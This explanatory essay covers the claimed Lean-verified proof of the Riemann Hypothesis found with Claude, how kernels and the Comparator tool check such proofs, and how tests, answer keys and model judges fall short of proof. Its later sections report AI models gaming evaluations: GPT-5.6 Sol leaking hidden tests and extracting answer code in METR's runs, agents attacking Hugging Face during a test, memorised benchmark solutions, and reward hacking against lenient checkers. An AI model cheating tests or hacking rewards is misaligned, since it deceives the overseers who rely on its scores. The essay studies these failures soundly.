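An author can declare further axioms, including one that asserts the theorem itself, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from them. Lean's placeholder `sorry` fills a gap in an unfinished proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals both, because it lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns about tactics such as `native_decide`, which leave part of the checking to Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. Without such tactics, an accepted proof establishes that the statement follows from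 the listed axioms, provided the kernel works correctly.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which has a finite value when the real part of the complex number *s* is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below any given size stays very close to its expected value.

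Mathlib states the hypothesis in one line of Lean. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number *s*,

if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* ≠ 1, and *s* ≠ −2(*n* + 1) for all *n* = 0, 1, 2, …, then Re(*s*) = 1/2.

In words, the statement is that if zeta is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because a function in Lean must have some value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported on this formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the claimed proof, so the person claiming the proof did not choose the wording.

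That person was Levent Alpöge, a number theorist. On 20 November 2026 he posted a four-page note saying he believed he had found a proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting, and that he credited Claude with the crucial steps. He admitted that his own account of those steps, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", but said the Lean code should settle any doubt.

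The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, called modules. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge said that a written version would be unreadable. Press reports put a machine-generated draft at more than 250,000 pages, but that figure may be unreliable, since IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge later apologised for a joke about it.

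There was reason to be suspicious of this proof, because claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, and because this one came from an Anthropic employee in the week the company floated on the stock market. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask of any proof described as checked in Lean. Is the statement right? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

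On 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four questions in the proof's favour, certified both the statement and the proof, and said they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Much of the evidence is in *RH Lean proof* (2026), a public log by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. He found that every module compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Mathlib's three usual axioms. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, byte for byte. He needed to check this because a dishonest author could supply an altered library that defined `riemannZeta` differently to make the theorem easier to prove.

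Sutherland and others then ran several kernels on the proof. Some kernels checked the compiled modules one by one, while others read an export, a plain listing of every definition and proof term, of about 62 gigabytes.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, module by module | accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, on the full export | accepted in 27 min 42 s, using 80 parallel threads |
| con-leche, on the full export | accepted in 3 min 15 s, using 64 threads |
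| lean4lean, module by module | accepted all 175,187, five of them after a rerun with a higher limit on computing steps |
| con-ron, on the full export | accepted by 22 November |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels, on the full export | still running on 22 November |
| Comparator, from start to finish | statements and axioms passed; kernel stages still running on 22 November |

The runs at the bottom of the table were slow because Lean's own kernels use a single thread. *Claude face à Riemann*, on menow.fr, reports that Sutherland's log still listed some full replays as unfinished at 16:10 UTC on 22 November. The communities had therefore certified the proof before the complete Comparator run that, as Maier notes, Buzzard was waiting for. Their statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the export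 had not produced a verdict, so the certification relied on somebody else's run or on the module-by-module replay. The gap is small either way, because other kernels had already accepted the same export.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Claude helped to check a proof that it had helped to find. This would be a serious weakness if everyone had to take his word for the results, but dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician's Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) describes a separate build, run without network access on the LUMI supercomputer, in which the digital fingerprints of two compiled files matched Sutherland's. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the export and repeat the test.

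The code proves the original Riemann Hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... Mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for broader families of functions, which the proof does not cover, so the result is narrower than some headlines suggested.

### Comparing the theorem with the question

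Buzzard's third question, whether the code proves the intended statement, is harder to answer when the code comes from someone with a reason to cheat. Compiling a Lean file runs code that could interfere with the checking, and a theorem named `riemannHypothesis` could state anything.

In June 2026, Lean FRO launched Comparator, a tool for this problem. The user writes a challenge file containing the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. According to Lean FRO's *Comparator* documentation, the tool compiles each file in a sandbox that limits which files the code can change, then exports the result as plain data. It then compares every definition that the theorem's statement uses between the two files, down to the basic ones built into Lean. Finally, it checks the solution's axioms against a permitted list and replays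 the solution through the kernel.

If everything passes, Comparator guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only the permitted axioms, and satisfies the kernel. The guarantee depends on six assumptions:

1. The user controls or trusts everything that the challenge file imports, along with the project's build settings.
2. The user has not already compiled the solution or another hostile file, which might have altered the challenge.
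3. The sandbox and export programs are installed where Comparator can find them.
4. The sandbox works, and the solution does not exploit a bug to escape from it.
5. Lean's kernel is correct. If the user also switches on nanoda, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.
6. The user is not running Comparator from an account with special privileges.

Only the fifth is about logic, and the rest are about ordinary computer security. The security concerns are real, since the documentation gives a command to guard against a known sandbox vulnerability that a later version of Linux was due to fix.

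Comparator can also handle challenges that leave a definition open. For example, a challenge might ask for a number called `large` and a proof that it is greater than 37. A solver can define `large` as 38, prove the inequality and pass. But suppose the user wants to know whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and asks the solver to fill in a statement called `ChallengeSolution` and prove

`RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution`

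where the arrow means "is true exactly when". The user is hoping for `True` or `False`. The solver can instead define `ChallengeSolution` as `RiemannHypothesis`. The theorem now states that the Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when the Riemann Hypothesis is true, which takes one line to prove. The kernel is right to accept it, and the user has learned nothing. Lean FRO therefore says that another verifier, possibly a person, must always look at solutions to open-definition challenges. For a yes-or-no question, the user could also avoid the problem by posting two ordinary challenges, one for the conjecture and one for its negation.

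The challenge for Alpöge's proof had no open definitions, contained five fixed statements, and imported only Mathlib. Two separate tools, Comparator and a mode of con-leche, found that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

Even if the challenge and the solution match perfectly, they could still share one error, a wrong definition of zeta in Mathlib. A person has to read the definitions to rule this out, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted these. Loeffler and Stoll's project also provides indirect evidence, because it used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would probably have failed if the definitions had been badly wrong.

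A further test avoids the zeta function altogether. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number *n* above 5,040,

σ(*n*) < *e*^γ × *n* × ln ln *n*,

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n* and γ is a constant, about 0.577. For *n* = 10,080 the divisors add up to 39,312, just under the bound of about 39,878. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, and that the combined result passed a full Comparator run. Someone who is unsure about Mathlib's definition of zeta can read this much simpler statement instead.

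### What if the kernel is wrong?

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a verdict to be reliable. For a Lean proof it includes the kernel and the computer it runs on, and carelessness can make it much larger. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in a project's own files can spoil the verification. This warning applies to people who compile a project and trust the output. The checks on the Riemann export avoided much of this risk because an export is data and cannot run code.

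A bug in the kernel itself is worse because, in classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so one false theorem can be enough to prove anything. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a short news summary, mentions a kernel bug in the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Developers fix such bugs by correcting the kernel and replaying existing proofs through the new version. Proofs that never relied on the bug will pass again, so most authors need to do nothing.

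Honest mathematicians are unlikely to hit an obscure kernel bug by accident. An AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept is more likely to hit one, because a bug may be easier to find than a proof. It would be unwise to rely on a single kernel for a 17-million-line proof that nobody has read.

One precaution is to check a proof with several kernels. Since April 2026, Lean FRO has run the *Lean Kernel Arena*, a public comparison of kernels that other people have written in languages including Rust, Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX. A false proof would have to get past every kernel used to check it, and when two kernels give different results, developers know that at least one needs attention. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. That is a good argument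 about programming slips, but it is weaker if the rules of Lean's logic are flawed, because every kernel that follows them will have the same flaw.

Another precaution is to prove that a kernel is correct. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presented the first complete checker for the current version of Lean other than the official one. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the official checker, but Carneiro wrote it in Lean, which makes it possible to state and prove theorems about it. The con-leche and con-ron checkers go further, each with a formal proof that it accepts no false proof. These soundness proofs assume set theory, which most mathematicians already rely on, and they address flaws in the logic as well as in the programming. Some trust is still needed, because someone must check the soundness proofs too and the computer must run the checker correctly.

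Requiring every kernel to accept a proof makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common. When Sutherland ran older copies of con-leche and con-ron, both declined the Riemann proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. lean4lean ran out of steps on five modules. All three reported that they could not finish, not that they had found an error, so he could use a newer version or raise the step limit. A checker that could only accept or reject would have made a correct proof look doubtful.

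### Results without a formal proof

OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had fully formulated its results in Lean. The result concerns a version of the equations with an outside force. The official description of the prize problem allows such a force, but a mathematician has to read the description to find that out, because Lean's kernel can only confirm the theorem in the file.

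A formal proof doesn't settle who deserves credit, either. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also made progress on the problem.

In October OpenAI published more manuscripts from the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes claim. OpenAI counts 722 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), while Mehta gives 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Many have Lean proofs, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's caution that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. When a result has a Lean proof, an expert can read the statement and the definitions behind it and leave the kernel to check the argument. For the rest, someone must follow the argument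 or rely on a model's judgement of it.

Human refereeing can be slow and inconclusive. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka recounts that after four years a panel of twelve referees said it was "99% sure" of the proof. Hales then started a project to formalize the proof so that a computer could check it, which took from 2003 to 2014. AI has made formalization much faster. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines.

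A journal that accepted only formal proofs would reject correct manuscripts because nobody had translated them into Lean. This would restrict how authors present a proof, though not how they find it, and it would affect some authors more than others. Lean can check a proof that uses an unfamiliar method, but a theorem is hard to state in Lean if the library lacks the definitions for its subject. Ashvin Swaminathan of the start-up Axiom Math described algebraic geometry as a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics. His company announced that it had filled much of the gap by translating the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into roughly 16 million lines of checked code. Axiom has a commercial interest in describing the gap as large, but missing definitions may indeed prevent authors in some fields from using Lean.

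### Certainty without understanding

Many mathematicians want more from a proof than a guarantee that the theorem is true. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* values proofs for "imparting understanding" as well as for certainty. By that standard, the Riemann proof only half succeeded. Maier wrote in late November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. Alpöge said that he was releasing it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint, 2026). James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields Medal winner, was "super excited" about the solution but found its origin in AI "slightly unsatisfying".

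The objection is partly practical. Famous problems attract effort because their solutions are likely to need ideas that are useful elsewhere, and a checker's verdict doesn't provide those ideas. Hector Pasten, a mathematician at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, said that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians would have to understand the proof to use that dictionary.

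It is valuable to be certain that a theorem is true, even if nobody understands the proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis. Those that need only the versions Alpöge proved no longer depend on an unproved assumption, and mathematicians can rely on them without reading his code. People can also understand a proof without being certain that it is correct. Experts could follow the many ideas in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but reviewers found a gap that took him and Richard Taylor a year to repair.

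The reply seems right but incomplete, because the kernel gives authors no reason to write clearly. It accepts 17 million uncommented lines as readily as it would a short proof with one good idea, so an author who cares only about the verdict can stop once the proof passes, and explaining the proof takes additional work.

A formal proof can make that work easier. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map produced by volunteers, divides the argument into 14 components. The volunteers also checked two of the argument's implications in isolation. For one of these, they used Lean to confirm that a certain estimate about primes implies the Riemann Hypothesis, with the estimate itself treated as an assumption. A reader can study this part without mastering the much harder argument for the estimate. Because the kernels have accepted the whole proof,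 readers can spend months on it with little risk of discovering that it is wrong. Alpöge plans to write the argument up properly and expects it to become far simpler.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, wants a proof to be both correct and understood. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians around the world. On 22 November its website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the institute described the proof as "found and formally verified" but expected the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It acknowledged that the rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but maintained that their principles, correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding,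 remain valid. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. The two-year wait had apparently not begun, because it starts with publication in a qualifying outlet and Alpöge had so far released only a note and the code on his own website.

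## How far can tests, answer keys and model judges stand in for a proof?

Most work people give AI systems has no formal statement for a kernel to check. To check whether a model has repaired a program or solved an exam question, developers usually compare its answer with a known one, run tests, or ask another model to judge it. These checks are easy to run, but they can accept wrong work and reject correct work. How much to trust an acceptance depends on how often the checker makes each mistake and how often the solver is right.

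### Three substitutes for a proof

Answer matching requires an answer key. A program finds the model's final answer and compares it with the key, either character by character or in a way that allows for different notation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example where this choice matters. The problem is to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has it with probability 1/5. The answer in the key is 448/15625. A model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but a checker designed for fractions rejected it.

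If an answer key is correct, any answer that matches it is also correct. But someone must already know the answer to write the key, so answer keys are useful for training and testing models but not for checking new results.

Unit tests are small programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, a model's repair has to pass two sets of tests. One set failed on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed, and the other already passed and should still pass. Tests can check code that nobody has written before, but only on the inputs that the test writer chose. For example, if a function should return the larger of two numbers and the tests try only (2, 5) and (1, 9), a function that always returns the second number will pass.

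A model judge is a language model that reads the work and gives a verdict. It can assess work that may have no answer key or test, such as a medical explanation or a legal argument. Developers sometimes give the judge a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should satisfy. The judge then makes several narrower judgements instead of one broad one, though it can still get each of them wrong.

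The same 2025 paper compares a rule-based checker with a model judge on a model's answers to 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Since at least 81 answers were correct, at most 419 were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 40% of those. One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The model miscopied the sum and left its answer box empty, but the judge accepted its response. Other judges may do much better, but a judge can write a fluent verdict without having checked anything.

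### Training on the verdicts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trains a model on verdicts like these and does not score its chain of thought separately. According to *P2S*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, a model can earn the reward by matching a known answer, passing unit tests or choosing the correct option. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) applies the method to mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks.

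Training still changes the chain of thought, because the reward for the answer applies to all of the text that led to it. In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two of eight attempts match the key. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempts each get an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training then makes the text of the two successful attempts more probable, including any false steps, such as two errors that cancel out. It makes the text of the other six less probable, including any sound steps. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are identical, so they provide no training signal.

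Zhong and colleagues object that rewarding only outcomes can lead models to take shortcuts based on flawed logic, and they would score the reasoning steps as well. Critics also worry that outcome-only training narrows the range of a model's reasoning.

If a checker accepts a wrong answer, that attempt gets the same advantage as a correct one, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever got the answer accepted. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the developer wanted. Verifiable rewards therefore don't eliminate reward hacking, although *To Mix or To Merge* describes them as doing so. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based checkers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers, but more vulnerable when a model was trained against them. The training reward could rise without a matching improvement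 in the model's real performance.

Rule-based checkers, by contrast, often rejected correct answers, especially as the model they were checking became stronger. *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends using rules where they are accurate and combining them with a model where they are not. But a combination that accepts any answer either checker accepts will include the false acceptances of both. In the comparison on 500 problems, it would have let through all 168 of the judge's false acceptances. A program that recognises when two numbers are equal would have fixed the treasure example without this risk.

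### What is an accepted answer worth?

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are correct, and a checker accepts 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are correct, and the checker accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 45 of the 900 wrong ones. So 95 of the 140 accepted attempts are correct, or about 68%.

Now suppose the questions are harder and only 1% of attempts are correct. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker accepts 95 of the 100 correct ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about 16% of the accepted attempts are correct, although the checker is as accurate as before.

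The share of accepted attempts that are correct is the checker's precision. If *p* is the share of attempts that are correct, *t* the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong attempts that it accepts, then

precision = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

On hard questions, reducing *f* increases precision much more than raising *t*. When *p* is 1%, a checker that accepted every correct attempt would increase precision only from 16.1% to 16.8%. A checker that accepted 0.5% of wrong attempts instead of 5% would increase it to about 66%.

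It might seem that a patient user could get around this by asking the model again until the checker accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for what happens. If the model makes *N* independent attempts at a question and the user takes one of the accepted attempts at random,

chance of getting a correct answer = precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ),

where *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) is the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt. For the two examples, this gives:

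| Attempts | 10% correct: checker accepts something | 10% correct: user gets a correct answer | 1% correct: checker accepts something | 1% correct: user gets a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 77.9% | 52.8% | 45.6% | 7.3% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 67.9% | 99.8% | 16.1% |

More attempts make the user more likely to get an accepted answer, but the chance that an accepted answer is correct stays at 68% or 16%, whether it came on the first attempt or the hundredth. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) states the same limit for unlimited resampling.

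With a sound proof checker, *f* is zero, so every accepted proof is correct even if the model succeeds only once in a million attempts. This guarantee is much of what a formal proof adds. An error rate measured on a sample of answers is only an average over that sample, so it is weaker than the guarantee in Freivalds' test, which limits the chance of accepting each wrong answer. The measured rate can also rise if a model learns which wrong answers pass, as happened with the model-based checkers in training.

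### More attempts and more judges

Resampling can make accepted answers less reliable if questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a model gets 10% of attempts right on half of the questions and 1% on the other half. About 53% of the answers that the checker accepts at the first attempt are correct, because most of them come from the easier questions. If the user resamples until the checker has accepted an answer to every question, half of the accepted answers are to the harder questions, and only about 42% of all accepted answers are correct.

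*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the unit tests in the HumanEval benchmark to check programs written by models, then ran the programs that passed on HumanEval+, which has many more tests, to find out which were really correct. Programs that passed the first tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited attempts, many of these models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models.

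Stroebl and colleagues also penalized accepting a faulty program. A correct program earned 1 point, and a faulty one that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free. When the penalty was larger than the reward for a correct program, the best number for a weak model could be zero. The models are now old, but the argument applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong work.

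Iyengar later found that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass HumanEval's tests. Across 17 models, the share that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, because they measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed. Suppose all correct programs pass. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is about 12%, so the strong model is still the safer choice.

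Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised both figures, to 95.5% and 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote still accepted many of them. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. Using nine verdicts cut the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and raised the final success rate by between 1.2 and 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts.

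Even the judges on the mathematics problems would seem reliable on easy questions. If a model is right 90% of the time and these error rates hold, about 94% of the answers the judge accepts are correct, only 4 percentage points more than without the judge. A high success rate after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the judge is reliable. Iyengar recommends testing the checker on a small sample with known answers, and again whenever the solver changes.

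### Passing without doing the task

A correct answer can come from an unsound argument. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found such false positives across different models, datasets and sampling methods, and making more attempts did not solve the problem. False positives most affected the measure that counts a question as solved if any attempt matches the answer key, presumably because each attempt is another chance to be right by luck.

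*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models on 32 questions that a baseline model had each answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with faulty reasoning. By the study's count, the reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The questions seem to invite this kind of error, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary ones. But the results show that the strongest models of 2025 still had this problem, and that a score based on answer matching can overstate how well a model reasons.

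With software, a model can go further and interfere with the test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried in June 2026 to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task does not allow. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

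The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three ways of scoring cheating have problems. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have done the work honestly, which nobody tested. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not regard any of the resulting figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that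 the model was not far beyond its competitors.

All three also depend on someone noticing the cheating, and a test that a model has fooled will not reveal it. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), another AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. METR later found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

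A model can also pass by remembering the solution. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as described. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark's tasks, trying different prompts for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original repair exactly from a short snippet of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another repair word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a third repair from the task's ID alone. Models can also copy a solution if they can find it during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped a different test, SWE-Bench Pro, after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

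### Correct work that fails

A false rejection does the most harm when the model has only one attempt. Iyengar examined a software agent that resolved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt at each. Filtering its repairs through a model judge reduced this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct repairs and the agent had no others to replace them.

Tests that reject correct solutions can also prescribe a method. For one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. OpenAI had tried to prevent such faults in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks and OpenAI kept 500 that it believed were sound. But in the February audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks and found serious faults in about 82 (59.4%).

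Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, and the 49 whose tests required particular implementation details are about 10%. The real shares may be higher, because the audit left out the tasks that OpenAI's model o3 consistently solved. The tests for those tasks must accept at least one approach, but they might reject others that o3 never tried.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which takes longer and more realistic tasks from the histories of software projects, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Researchers assisted by AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review,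 with five engineers on each flagged task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises this as about 30% of tasks being broken, but not all of these have tests that reject correct solutions. The figure combines four faults:

- tests that insist on details the prompt does not specify
- prompts that leave out requirements the tests enforce
- prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour
- tests that check too little, so that incomplete work passes

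The last fault produces false acceptances. The agent-assisted review judged it the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. The two reviews nearly agree on the share of tasks with other faults, at 23.3% and 24.7%. In roughly a quarter of the tasks, a model could do what the prompt asked and still fail.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a quarter of the tasks rejected every solution that merely followed the prompt, no model could score much above 75% without meeting requirements the prompt left out. The 80.3% score suggests that models met some of these requirements, either by guessing them from the surrounding code or by recalling them from memory.

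OpenAI points out that programmers wrote these tests to check a particular change, often after long discussions with colleagues. The tests worked well enough for that, since everyone involved knew what the change would look like. Training a model with the same tests as a reward would teach it to make those programmers' choices, even where other choices were equally good.

Rubrics raise the same issue. *Curing Miracle Steps* proposes them because a judge with a rubric can reject a correct answer that has no valid argument behind it. But whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate valid arguments. If the task is to factor 8,633, the rubric point "shows that the two factors multiply to 8,633" allows any method, while "tests the primes in order" excludes Fermat's. If an answer must satisfy every point, longer rubrics also cause more false rejections. A judge that recognises each satisfied point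 95% of the time, with independent errors, will pass a perfect answer on all five points of a rubric only 77% of the time.

A model judge's general instructions can restrict how a model reasons, even without a rubric for the particular question. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs a model judge to look for flawed reasoning behind correct answers. The instructions tell the judge to ignore writing style, but they list random guessing and skipping intermediate steps as flaws. A solver who guesses 89 and 97, multiplies them and gets 8,633 has proved that they are factors, but would fail by this standard. A solver who writes 8,633 = 93² − 4² without explaining where 93 came from might fail too. If developers use the judge's verdicts as a reward, the model being trained will learn to write the required intermediate steps, whether or not the argument needs them.

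## Does checking each written step improve on checking the answer?

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a right answer reached through a false statement. A model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the daily number, and got the correct answer, 12. A checker that reads every line could reject this solution. Developers have built such checkers since 2022, usually as process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution.

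### Building a process reward model

The developer first has to decide what counts as a step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) taught their solver to start each step on a new line by briefly training it on correct solutions laid out that way. They meant to teach only the format.

The steps then need labels, which can come from three sources:

- **People.** Lightman and colleagues' labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.
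- **A stronger model.** This costs less, but the new checker may learn the stronger model's mistakes.
- **Sampled continuations.** A program cuts the solution off after a step, has a model finish it several times, and records how often the answer matches the key. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) notes that these labels are percentages, whereas human labels are 0 or 1.

The checker learns to predict the label at the end of each step. To rank whole solutions, the developer has to combine the scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them to estimate the probability that every step is correct. A solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.405, and one with three scores of 0.8 gets 0.512, so a single doubtful step can lower a solution's rank.

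### What a sampled continuation measures

A label from sampled continuations measures how likely a step is to lead to the correct answer, not whether the step is valid. Suppose a solver factoring 8,633 writes the false equation 93² = 8,650. If the model that writes the continuations corrects the mistake and reaches 89 × 97 in seven of eight attempts, the false step scores 87.5%. Another solver correctly sets out to write 8,633 as a difference of two squares. If the model handles that method badly and reaches the answer in only one of eight attempts, the valid step scores 12.5%.

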